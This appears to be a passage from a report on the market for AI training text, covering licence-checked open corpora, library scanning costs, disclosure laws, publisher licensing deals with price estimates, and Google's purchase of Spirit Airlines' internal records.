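Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) accepted more licence labels in *Common Corpus*. Most of their scientific papers come through OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues excluded because its licence information is unreliable. They also used transcripts of 2 million YouTube videos that uploaders had marked as free to reuse. Kandpal and colleagues rejected that collection and chose over 2,000 channels by hand, looking for ones that publish their own material. For old books and newspapers, Langlais and colleagues relied on the libraries' statements about rights, and where they couldn't, they applied their own rules based on the author's lifetime and the date of the work.

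In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) applied stricter tests of licence and quality to the German part of Common Corpus, cutting it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. The cut combines both tests, so it isn't an error rate for licences, but even if licences account for only half of it, nearly a fifth of the tokens failed the licence test. They then added other sources to reach 154.56 billion tokens. They accepted the licence labels of national libraries, universities and government agencies without auditing them, and acknowledge that some may be wrong. They also kept 14.5 billion tokens from the YouTube collection that Kandpal and colleagues had rejected.

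| Collection | Size | Main contents | How the compilers checked rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | Books, mostly 1820 to 1920 | Looked up every volume in HathiTrust's database |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Government records, old books and newspapers, science, code | Trusted most labels, with their own rules for some old works |
| The Common Pile | 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens before filtering | Papers, code, government records, books | Took only sources where the owner seemed to have set the licence |
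| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | Newspapers (47 percent), books and other cultural texts (35 percent) | Trusted labels from established institutions |

Of the rights-checked collections, the Common Pile is the strictest and has also produced the best models. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The Common Pile model beat the Common Corpus model on every benchmark, though the comparison is a little unfair because the benchmarks were in English and much of Common Corpus isn't. A model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered set of ordinary web pages with no licence check, won most of the tests. The Common Pile model won on school and university subjects but did badly on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages, which people rarely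 publish under an open licence.

Langlais and colleagues describe their two small models as comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but less so for story endings. The larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 79.7 percent of the time, against 79.9 percent for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model from Google. On a test of picking the right ending for a story from two choices, their model scored 52.6 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while Gemma scored 59.4 percent.

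Gienapp and colleagues present a corpus and the software that cleaned it, but no model, so it is harder to say how good the German Commons is for training. In the Norwegian experiment, newspapers improved a model more than any other kind of text, but those newspapers were modern, while the German ones are largely historical.

### Who pays for the scanning

Cleaning Harvard's text took days on one computer, but scanning it meant turning 394 million pages. At a hypothetical 10 cents a page, scanning would cost $39 million, or about $160 per million tokens, which is twice the price per token of a $10 novel. Unlike books a developer buys, library books can't be cut up for scanning because the library wants them back.

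Somebody must spend the $39 million before there is any text to use, and afterwards nobody can own it. Once a library publishes the scans, every developer has them, including those that paid nothing, so each would rather wait for another to pay. A developer that does pay will usually want something in return, such as getting the files first or keeping them from rivals.

In the discussion that PatentPilotAI started, a library employee quoted Google's agreement with the British Library, which became public after a freedom of information request. The agreement required the library to use its best efforts to stop others from downloading its digital copies for commercial purposes and to prevent large parts of them from spreading. A later post cited a policy report which found that Google's commercial exclusivity typically lasts 15 years.

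The people in the thread disagreed about whether Harvard had ever accepted such limits. One of them said the Harvard corpus contains only books that Google scanned by 2010, 15 years before the books were released in 2025, though the timing could be a coincidence. Google did help retrieve the volumes and clear the way for AI developers to use them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* (2025).

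Microsoft and OpenAI supported the Harvard project with unrestricted gifts, and Meta and the trading firm Jane Street had joined them by August 2026. Anyone can download the books, so the gifts didn't buy exclusivity. People had downloaded them more than 45,000 times, according to Harvard Law Today's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet*. Preparing text that Google had already scanned is cheap, so a rich company can pay for it without caring much who else benefits. I doubt that gifts on these terms would pay for scanning another million books.

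The University of Oxford's arrangement with OpenAI looks more like a trade, in which the library got scans and the developer got text. In March 2025 the university announced a collaboration that included digitising texts from the Bodleian, its main research library (Bodleian Libraries, *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*). In September 2026 the Guardian reported on internal documents which stated that OpenAI had put the material it digitised into its training set, according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). If OpenAI also had the files before anyone else, it gained early access, which is about the only advantage a library can offer for a public-domain book.

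Three days after that report, the Bodleian Libraries (2026) published an AI policy that commits them to put the integrity, provenance and long-term value of their collections first. It applies to partners as well as staff, but sets out principles rather than procedures. The policy followed a long consultation, so work on it probably began before the report appeared.

Other libraries are trying to run this work themselves. HathiTrust won a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation in August 2026 to open its 19 million volumes to AI research, as Cohen (2026) reported in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*. If its volumes are as long as Harvard's, they hold about 4.7 trillion tokens, a seventh of DeepSeek's pretraining set. The collection includes books still in copyright. The project covers only lawful, noncommercial uses, so companies that want this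 text for commercial models will have to look elsewhere. The partners also want the project's services to support themselves financially, which might eventually mean charging for access.

Boston Public Library has been scanning millions of pages of out-of-copyright newspapers, and the Harvard team is helping to extract the text. infoDOCKET's *A New Research Initiative From the Harvard Law School Library* (2024) reports that the team also plans to study how the newspapers affect what models can recall, so that other institutions can judge what their own collections might be worth. This is the right experiment for libraries, because most have no idea whether their holdings would improve a model.

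Libraries bargain from a weak position when they negotiate individually. Amanda Watson, who runs Harvard Law School's library, told Harvard Law Today that AI companies were already asking libraries for their collections or scraping their websites, often overwhelming them. Watson wants libraries to agree on shared terms instead of leaving "every library for itself". The Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) describes the same scraping in *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), a survey asking every national library in Europe how it publishes and governs its text datasets.

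Agreement among libraries on terms would matter most for books that several of them own. If ten libraries have the same 1890 atlas, a developer needs only one of them to say yes, so the price falls to roughly the cost of scanning it. A library with the only copy can ask for more, but probably only once, because the first buyer could lawfully republish the text unless a contract forbade it.

### Proving where a text came from

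Harvard's rights check was cheap because HathiTrust had already done the research. A local historical society with 10,000 uncatalogued volumes has no such research to consult. If a researcher earning $30 an hour needs 20 minutes to determine the rights status of each volume, the check costs $10 a volume. For novel-length books, that is $80 per million tokens, as much as a developer would pay for the same amount of text in used copies.

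Some searches for a rights holder will fail because the book is an orphan work, one that is probably still in copyright but whose owner nobody can find. The publisher may have gone bankrupt decades ago, or the author may have died without obvious heirs. Nobody can license such a book, and a developer that uses it anyway risks a lawsuit if the owner later comes forward. The Harvard team made the safe choice and left out volumes of unknown status, but a seller who does the same will have less to sell.

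A genuine licence may also not cover all the text it appears to cover. FineWeb and several other large web collections have open licences that apply to the collection but not to the individual pages, which still belong to whoever wrote them. Kandpal and colleagues describe other problems, such as a public-domain government report that quotes a book still in copyright, or an owner who changes a licence after the compiler has copied the text. They also avoid text written by models trained on unlicensed work, because it isn't settled whether such text can be openly licensed.

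So a careful buyer would want more from a seller than a folder of files and a sentence saying that the seller owns them. At a minimum, I think it would ask for:

- A list of every document with its author, date and origin, so that the buyer can remove one document later without throwing away the rest.
- The reason the seller may pass on each document, whether that is expired copyright, a licence or a transfer from the author, and the countries where the reason holds.
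- Any earlier contract that limits use, like the ones Google made with libraries.
- The names of others who already have copies, since this affects both exclusivity and how likely the buyer is to own the text already.
- A note of what software has done to the text, with the original files where they survive.
- A promise to cover the buyer's losses if the rights turn out to be wrong.

These records would also help a buyer spot tampered text, which is a worse problem in open marketplaces. The last item may be the hardest for a small seller to provide. Harvard asks its users to protect it against legal claims, which is reasonable when the books are free, but a developer paying for a corpus will want that protection from the seller. A promise from a historical society with $50,000 in the bank isn't worth much against a copyright claim.

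### What developers must disclose

The EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the European Union to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

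The Commission's template for the summary requires much more detail about web data than about purchased data. A developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of the websites it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. For text licensed from rights holders, it need only say whether it has such agreements and what types of content they cover, so it could license a thousand small archives without naming any of them. It can describe private data from other suppliers in general terms if the dataset isn't publicly known. It reports the total amount of text in broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens.

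California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes a little closer to identifying the sellers of training data. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians that developers released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post a summary of its training datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The summary only has to be "high-level", and the law sets no penalty of its own.

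Neither law requires developers to disclose what they paid, so an archive's owner can't use the disclosures to work out a fair price. But the laws do give buyers a practical reason to ask for better records. A developer must state whether its data includes personal information, and it can't do that for an archive if the seller doesn't know.

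## News, scholarly and forum archives licensed by their publishers

The best evidence on archive prices comes from news publishers, academic presses and the discussion site Reddit. Several are publicly traded and report their income to investors, and journalists have uncovered many of the other sums. These sellers can also prove their rights more easily than a historical society could, since a newspaper usually owns what its staff write and can license millions of articles in one contract.

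The largest known licensing deal is worth more than $250 million. Developers at first paid mainly to train on archives, but most new deals give them continuing access to fresh articles, which their chatbots look up to answer questions. This change suits publishers with a newsroom better than owners of old text.

### The main deals and where the figures come from

In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, had signed a five-year licence with OpenAI worth more than $250 million. The business news site Quartz calls it the largest AI content licence whose value is known, and gives figures for most of the deals below.

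| Seller | Buyer | Sum | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250 million | 5 years | Press report |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million a year | 3 years | Press report |
| Reddit | Several developers | $203 million in total | 2 to 3 years | Share prospectus |
| Reddit (probably part of the total above) | Google | about $60 million a year | not public | Press report |
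| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 to $25 million a year | not public | Press report |
| People Inc. (magazines) | OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | not public | Press report |
| Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider) | OpenAI | about $13 million a year | 3 years | Press report |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5 to $10 million a year | not public | Press report |
| Wiley (academic) | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million | not public | Press report |
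| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | $10 million at first | not public | Press report |

Reddit's total of $203 million is the most reliable figure, because the company published it in the prospectus for its 2024 share sale, where a false statement can bring lawsuits from investors. Reddit signed the contracts in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and the buyers use its posts to train language models. If Google pays $60 million a year, it accounts for $120 to $180 million of the total over two to three years, so Reddit depended heavily on one customer for its licensing income.

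A press report may not make clear whether a sum is guaranteed or is the most the seller could earn. Some companies publish their licensing income but combine it with other revenue. Informa expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024, most of it beyond the initial Microsoft payment.

The price per million tokens of News Corp's archive is a guess, because the archive's size isn't public. The newspapers in the Norwegian experiment contained 9 billion words, or about 11 billion tokens. If News Corp's archive were the same size, OpenAI would be paying about $22,000 per million tokens, and if it were ten times larger, $2,200. Both figures are far above the roughly $80 per million tokens that a developer pays for used books, but OpenAI also gets five years of new articles and probably some protection from a lawsuit.

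Academic prices are easier to compare, because buyers negotiate them by the book or article. *AI Licensing* (Haynes, 2025), a pricing guide that a consultancy wrote for the non-profit publisher CABI, lists the rates in deals the consultancy had come across. These licences let the buyer train on the text forever but not show it to users. The table converts the rates to prices per token, assuming 100,000 words for a book and 6,000 for an article.

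| Text | Price per item | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Academic monograph | $100 to $1,500 | $800 to $12,000 |
| Journal article, clean file | $3 to $15 | $400 to $2,000 |
| Journal article, scanned | $1 to $5 | $130 to $670 |
| Out-of-copyright book not yet online | $3.25 | $26 |

Haynes advises publishers on selling AI rights and may have heard more about good deals than bad ones, but the price differences are still informative. A clean file of a journal article costs about three times as much as a scan. A public-domain book sells for only a few dollars, even when the seller has the only digital copy.

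Haynes also suggests that developers who buy and scan printed books could license the files for nearly the same cost. That might be true of new academic monographs, which are expensive, but not of used copies at around $10.

Buyers tell academic publishers that prices will fall, because each additional book adds less to a model already trained on many. Buyers benefit from this argument, but it also fits the experiments on marginal value. Haynes recommends weighing the argument against the chance that a specialist publisher gains by withholding its text.

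### Why developers now pay for continuing access

An archive is worth most to a developer that hasn't trained on it. Suppose a publisher has 500,000 old articles, adds 20,000 a year, and licenses the existing archive for training at $2 an article, or $1 million. A year later, only 20,000 articles are new to the developer, and licensing those at the same rate would bring in $40,000.

A developer may have trained on an archive before licensing it. Price (2026), summarising a report by the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, writes in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* that many negotiations focus on future use because developers have already trained on so much of the publishers' text. A publisher can't withhold text the developer already has, so it must either sue over past use or sell something new.

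A model's training text doesn't cover events after it was collected, so a chatbot has to retrieve a recent article to answer a question about yesterday's council vote. Because it needs new articles every day, the publisher can charge for each period of access or for each use.

A publisher can't charge whatever it likes, because copyright protects the wording of an article and not the facts in it. Dozens of outlets report an election result, and a developer needs only one of them, but an investigation or a tested recipe is harder to replace.

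Rob Kelly, founder of the newsletter Media and the Machine, has tracked public AI content licensing deals since January 2023 and had found 91 by June 2026. In the newsletter's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly counts 2 deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025 that provide live access or require the developer to credit the source, and projects 34 for 2026. These deals made up a sixth of all public deals in 2023 and two fifths in 2024, and would make up nearly all of the 36 projected for 2026.

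The counts are rough. Kelly lists 12 deals for 2023 and 28 for 2024, leaving 51 for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the dip Kelly describes in 2025. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, and private deals may be more likely to cover training alone. The shift among public deals is large enough to hold despite these problems.

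Meta is licensing publishers' work to support its assistant, Muse, which it is launching in new countries, where people ask it about local news, sport and politics. In December 2025 it signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast has since joined them. One publishing consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's writing about products could also help Meta's shopping features. People Inc., which owns People magazine and Allrecipes, describes its Meta deal as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee.

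The news site Axios is preparing feeds of its articles for AI models and agents (Peterson, 2026, *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*). The first licensing contracts mostly paid flat annual fees, so sellers earned nothing extra if a chatbot became popular. Reddit has discussed a deal with Google and OpenAI that would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers.

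Haynes suggests charging a large company $50 a year to use an open-access book in a chatbot that looks things up, and $150 to train on it forever. At those rates, the publisher earns as much from access as from training after three annual payments, and more after that. For subscription products, Haynes suggests a training fee of fifteen times the annual rate, on the assumption that research stays useful for about fifteen years. A buyer that expects to replace its model within two years probably won't accept that assumption.

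Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues against pricing training and access separately. A chatbot can summarise a new article only because its model learned to read and write from older ones, so a fee for access alone leaves the training unpaid. This is a reasonable account of where the value came from but a weak bargaining position, because a developer that has finished training has no commercial reason to pay for it unless a court makes it.

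### Small, local and non-English publishers

OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, according to Price, and Microsoft opened its content marketplace with eight invited publishers. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in smaller languages are largely absent. Brookings calls this a structural feature of the market, and the sellers' economics mostly support this view.

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google signs a few more. This makes sense if a developer mainly wants a reliable account of the day's events, since a second national newspaper repeats much of the first and so adds little.

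A local newspaper covers stories that nobody else does, but its archive is too small to justify the cost of negotiating a license. A weekly that printed 30 articles of 600 words in every issue for twenty years would have an archive of 31,200 articles, or about 23 million tokens. At $1 an article, the bottom of Haynes's range for scanned journals, the archive would sell for $31,200. If each side spent $15,000 on lawyers, their combined fees would equal all but $1,200 of the price.

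Google has less need to negotiate than other buyers. Brookings writes that a publisher can't keep its articles out of Google's AI products without also harming its visibility in search. A newspaper that relies on search would lose readers by refusing, so its threat to withhold text isn't credible. Even a site as large as Reddit has this problem. In July 2026 it was debating whether to renew its Google licence because AI answers were taking its traffic, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026).

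Publishers have responded by trying to bargain together. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and others founded Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) to agree common technical standards and licence terms. The New York Times has since joined (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). SPUR doesn't sell anything, and its members still make their own deals.

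The Internet Licensing Collective, until recently called the RSL Collective, sells a single licence to the text of all its members, who numbered about 1,500 media organisations by the Reuters Institute's count. A developer signs one contract instead of 1,500, which removes the cost that shuts out weekly newspapers. Yahoo became the first customer in November 2026, for its AI search engine Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo pays a percentage of its revenue that rises as the revenue grows, and the collective pays publishers according to how Yahoo uses their work.

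The collective hasn't disclosed the fee, and Yahoo isn't one of the companies that train the leading models. The rising percentage makes joining cheap for a small AI company, but a large one would pay the highest rate and needs the collective least, since it can sign deals with the biggest publishers directly.

Denmark has gone further than any other country in joint bargaining, with discouraging results so far. Nearly its whole news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, the DPCMO. The DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they show in results, but no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, who runs the DPCMO, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them.

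A group of publishers gets its bargaining power from being able to withhold a whole category of text, but the Danish group can withhold only future articles, for a market of about six million people. The older articles might not sell for much either, since in the Norwegian experiment, Norwegian newspapers barely improved a model that had already trained on plenty of other text.

### Closing the open copies

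A publisher that hopes to license its text has to stop buyers from getting it free elsewhere. Blocking crawlers from its own website isn't enough, because others keep copies. The best-known collection is the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages. A developer could read years of a newspaper there without visiting the newspaper's site. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) reports that publishers are now blocking this access too, while they pursue lawsuits over their articles.

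The blocks protect new pages, which are what buyers now want, but they can't recover old pages that developers have already collected. They also hinder readers, historians and reporters who use the Wayback Machine to see what a page said before someone changed or deleted it, and few of these people are training models.

Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let other software follow new posts, in November 2026, and to end its old public interface for collecting data in March 2027. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) notes that paying licensees keep their access. Reddit is also moving toward showing posts only to logged-in users, according to ykevinzhang's *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (2026).

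This makes Reddit's text scarcer but also harder for new readers to find. Its managers warned in October that daily users might fall by more than a tenth, mainly because Google's AI answers send it fewer visitors, and its shares fell 29 percent the next day. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes chief executive Steve Huffman as saying that people want Reddit and not a summary of it. If so, having to log in may not put many of them off. A small publisher that tried the same thing would probably just lose its readers.

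### Lawsuits over news

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Euronews described suits against OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity as active in May 2026. The DPCMO announced cases against OpenAI and LinkedIn in February 2026. It alleges that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024 and that it gave publishers no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

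News publishers may have a stronger claim when chatbots fetch their articles live than when models train on them. Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic relied on the fact that Claude's users never saw the authors' text, whereas a chatbot that fetches an article and restates it is closer to replacing the article. As of June 2026, courts had not ruled on the larger claims this could support, according to Brookings. It warns publishers against signing those claims away cheaply.

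Many companies sue some developers and license to others. News Corp has contracts with OpenAI and Meta, and its chief executive, Robert Thomson, calls the policy "woo and sue". Licences support the lawsuits by providing evidence that a market exists, and the lawsuits give other developers a reason to buy licences.

### Whether licensing can replace advertising

The analytics firm Mather Economics forecast in November 2026 that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue and, within three years, exceed the US display advertising market. The opposite forecast is that licensing will never bring most publishers meaningful money. Company results for 2026 can partly test both forecasts.

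People Inc. is the most encouraging case. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's licensing revenue rose 49 percent to $52.7 million in the third quarter, while digital advertising fell 8 percent. The licensing increase of roughly $17 million more than covered the $12 million decline in the rest of the digital business, but not the $25 million fall in print revenue, and the company is cutting 195 jobs.

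Not all of that money is for AI use, because People Inc. also counts revenue from Apple News, which shows its articles to human readers. The company named Apple News and Meta as significant contributors. The OpenAI contract alone would come to about $4 million a quarter.

News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta could together bring in up to $100 million a year, about 1 percent of the company's $9.03 billion revenue in the year to June 2026. It took in $363 million from advertising in the last quarter, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). At that rate, the deals would equal about 7 percent of a year's advertising revenue. Licensing existing articles costs very little, however, so the deals would have a proportionally greater effect on profit than on revenue.

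Reddit took in $805 million in the second quarter, $762 million of it from advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The other $43 million, or 5 percent, included data licences. Other revenue was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, when Reddit (2025) reported that advertising was growing ten times as fast. Google's reported $60 million a year is about what Reddit earns from advertising in a week, which explains why Reddit could consider giving up the licence.

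Publishers also hoped that chatbots would send readers to their sites, but this has mostly not happened. Price cites figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers. During 2025, the share of users who clicked through fell from 8.8 to 1.3 percent for publishers with licences and from 0.8 to 0.27 percent for those without. Licensed publishers still had nearly five times the click-through rate of unlicensed ones, so Brookings goes too far in concluding that the advantage of having a deal essentially evaporated. However, AI referrals were only 0.04 percent of all visits from outside sites.

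The Mather forecast looks much too high. The seven annual sums reported for News Corp, Reddit, the New York Times, People Inc., Axel Springer and the Financial Times total about $220 million. That is 15 percent of $1.5 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together earn many times as much. Private deals would raise the total, but if they were nearly large enough to close the gap, they would show up in the accounts of listed publishers.

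Mather based its estimate partly on how much training text improves a model. That may be a fair measure of what publishers contribute together, but each deal so far reflects the much smaller loss a developer would face without that one publisher. To collect anything close to 15 percent, publishers would have to withhold their work together from a developer that needed it. Danish publishers are better organised than almost any others, and they haven't yet got OpenAI to pay.

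## The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records to Google

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August Google agreed to pay $10 million for the airline's internal messages, files, software and operating records. Nobody outside Spirit had an archive of its staff's emails, whereas news publishers often negotiate over articles that developers have already collected. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, after the flight attendants' union won tighter privacy terms.

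The price works out to roughly $500 per million tokens of messages, though the true figure could easily be half that or several times as much. The dispute also showed that American bankruptcy law has a procedure for protecting a failed company's customers but nothing comparable for its staff.

### From the shutdown to the auction

Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024, recovered briefly, and filed again in August 2025. It cancelled all its flights on May 2, 2026. Six former employees sued on behalf of about 17,000 people who had lost their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026). They said Spirit had not given the 60 days' notice that federal law requires.

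To repay its creditors, Spirit then began selling its remaining assets, including takeoff slots at LaGuardia Airport, hangars, spare engines and flight simulators. The records were listed under a catch-all entry for other intangible assets, according to the lawyers Lowenthal and Black (2026) in *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. They add that email and chat archives were essentially worthless a few years ago. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, learned of the auction when members and staff found the plan buried in the bankruptcy filings, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

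Three companies bid on August 14. Google opened at $5 million. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI developers, countered with $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw records and remove the personal details itself, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. The third bidder has stayed anonymous.

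Spirit filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. that Friday and gave objectors until 4 p.m. on Monday. Bankruptcy sales often move this fast because a failed company's assets lose value while its costs continue. Judge Sean Lane was due to consider the sale that Wednesday, August 19. The union objected, and the hearing moved to September 9, then to October 14, and finally to November.

### What Google bought and what Spirit held back

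Spirit attached a schedule of its records to the sale agreement and marked each row as included or not. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) goes through the schedule row by row. The table lists the main entries and the staff records that the parties removed in November.

| Area | Sold | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million messages from Microsoft's Teams chat program | 15.8 million customer-service chats, 30.9 million call recordings |
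| Files | 37.7 million items from two Microsoft storage systems | |
| Software | 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines of code | |
| Staff | 175,658 employee records from 1986 on, 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 tax forms | Medical, drug-testing, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents (from November) |
| Passengers | 190 million booking records, after removal of personal details | 97.5 million customer profiles, 50.2 million loyalty accounts, 2.5 million disability service requests |

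Google also bought records of 763,391 flights, years of fares and crew schedules, maintenance logs, board presentations, merger papers and files from lawsuits.

News reports disagree about whether the sale includes passenger data. Broderick (2026) reported in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* that it included booking and frequent flyer information. ITPro reported in *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* that Google would get no loyalty records or other customer data. According to the schedule, both are partly right. Spirit excluded the loyalty accounts and customer profiles but included booking records going back to 2008, with 7.5 billion transactions.

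Those bookings first had to be de-identified, which means removing or replacing details that point to particular people. In October the court's privacy ombudsman recommended approving the sale with passengers' personal information left out, and the November terms exclude the customer list and personal data. The remaining data can show Google how seats on a route sold over time but isn't supposed to identify passengers.

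Other companies may still get the passengers' details. The August agreement barred Spirit from selling the records to anyone but Google, but let it sell its customer list, including how much each traveller spent per year, to travel and hospitality companies.

### The price per million tokens

Spirit counted its messages but not their words, so any price per million tokens depends on an assumption about length. Suppose the average email has 100 words, or 125 tokens, and the average Teams message has 10 words, or 12.5 tokens. Then:

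100 million emails × 125 tokens = 12.5 billion tokens

500 million Teams messages × 12.5 tokens = 6.25 billion tokens

$10 million ÷ 18,750 million tokens ≈ $533 per million tokens

All those messages would make up only 0.06 percent of DeepSeek's 33-trillion-token pretraining set, so Spirit's archive is a small corpus.

Much of the text is probably duplicated. A bulletin emailed to 4,600 crew members sits in 4,600 mailboxes, and a reply at the end of a long thread usually contains every message before it. If removing duplicates and cleaning the data cuts the text in half, the price Google paid per remaining token doubles. The table also shows results under Epoch's much lower assumptions of 50 words per email, about seven tokens per chat message, and only one unique email in ten.

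| What counts as text | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All emails and Teams messages | 18.75 billion | $533 |
| Half of them, after cleaning | 9.4 billion | $1,067 |
| All messages, plus stored files averaging 400 words | 37.6 billion | $266 |
| Messages at Epoch's lengths, one email in ten unique | 4.1 billion | $2,424 |

The estimate for the files is the least reliable, because many of them may be photographs, spreadsheets or copies. The code adds little to the total, since 30 million lines at ten tokens each come to 300 million tokens.

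The lowest price in the table is three times the roughly $80 per million tokens that a developer pays for used books, and the highest is well under the $4,100 implied by the licensing budget Meta once discussed. The range nearly matches the $400 to $2,000 that academic publishers charge for clean files of journal articles. That may be a coincidence, because Google wasn't buying only text. If half of the $10 million was for the fares, flight records and software, every price in the table falls by half.

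Google also pays for the cleaning, on top of the $10 million. The automatic part should be cheap. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, a language model could read every message for about $19,000. Having people check one message in every thousand, at a minute each, would take 10,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $30 an hour, or 3 percent of the price. Lawyers and a thorough outside review could cost much more.

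Trent Krupp, a commenter on X whom PPC Land quotes, put the "street value" of the records at three to five times what Google paid, and argued that Mercor should have bought them and resold them to several AI laboratories. His reasoning is sound, since the same text can be sold to more than one buyer. But Mercor, whose business is selling data to those laboratories, stopped bidding at $7.5 million, so it evidently expected to earn less from resale than Krupp thought it could.

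The winning bid may be less than the most Google would have paid, because Google only had to outbid Mercor. Spirit's bankruptcy may also have lowered the price, since the company sold the records as they were, with no guarantee that they were accurate or free of other people's rights. It promised only that it owned the records and could sell them, and that promise lapsed when the sale closed. One objector had already argued that the lot wrongly included the objector's intellectual property. A healthy company could offer better guarantees and might get a higher price, but its employees could object. Meta collected similar material from its own staff and paused the programme after they revolted, according to The Next Web.

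Spirit's employees got no share of the $10 million for writing the messages. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs. In *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026), Sara Nelson, the union's president, complained that Spirit's flight attendants hadn't received the vacation and sick pay they were due, and said that selling their data made it worse. The flight attendants may eventually get some of the money, because a bankrupt company's creditors include workers it owes wages.

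### A law for customers

The Bankruptcy Code has had rules on selling personal information since 2005. Congress added them after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer details it had promised never to share. A company whose privacy policy made such a promise can sell the information only in a way that fits the policy, or with a judge's approval after an ombudsman has had the chance to advise the court. The ombudsman looks at the company's policy, the harm the sale could do to customers' privacy, and ways to reduce that harm.

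These rules define personal information narrowly, as details that people give a company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. The home address that a passenger gives to buy a ticket counts, but the same person's address on a payroll form doesn't, because a job isn't a product or service. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's watchdog for bankruptcy cases, appointed an ombudsman for Spirit's asset sales in July, a month before the auction. But the law didn't give the ombudsman a role for the 175,658 employee records comparable to the one for customers' personal information.

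In the contract, Spirit and Google agreed to remove anything that could reasonably be linked to a "consumer", along with anything that applicable data protection laws treat as personal data. The contractor cleaning the records had to meet the de-identification standard in the California Consumer Privacy Act, even where the act wouldn't otherwise apply. The union and PPC Land both read these terms as protecting only customers.

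That reading is a little too strong. California defines a consumer as any resident of the state, and its privacy act has fully covered employees since 2023, so lawyers could argue that the contract protected the staff too. But few American privacy laws cover employees, and a flight attendant living in Florida, where Spirit had its headquarters, shouldn't have to rely on a California definition.

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that filed a brief supporting the union. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (2026), they pointed to another weakness. Google promised Spirit not to trace the records back to people, but the employees weren't part of that contract, so neither they nor their union could have enforced it. Spirit could have, but it was closing down.

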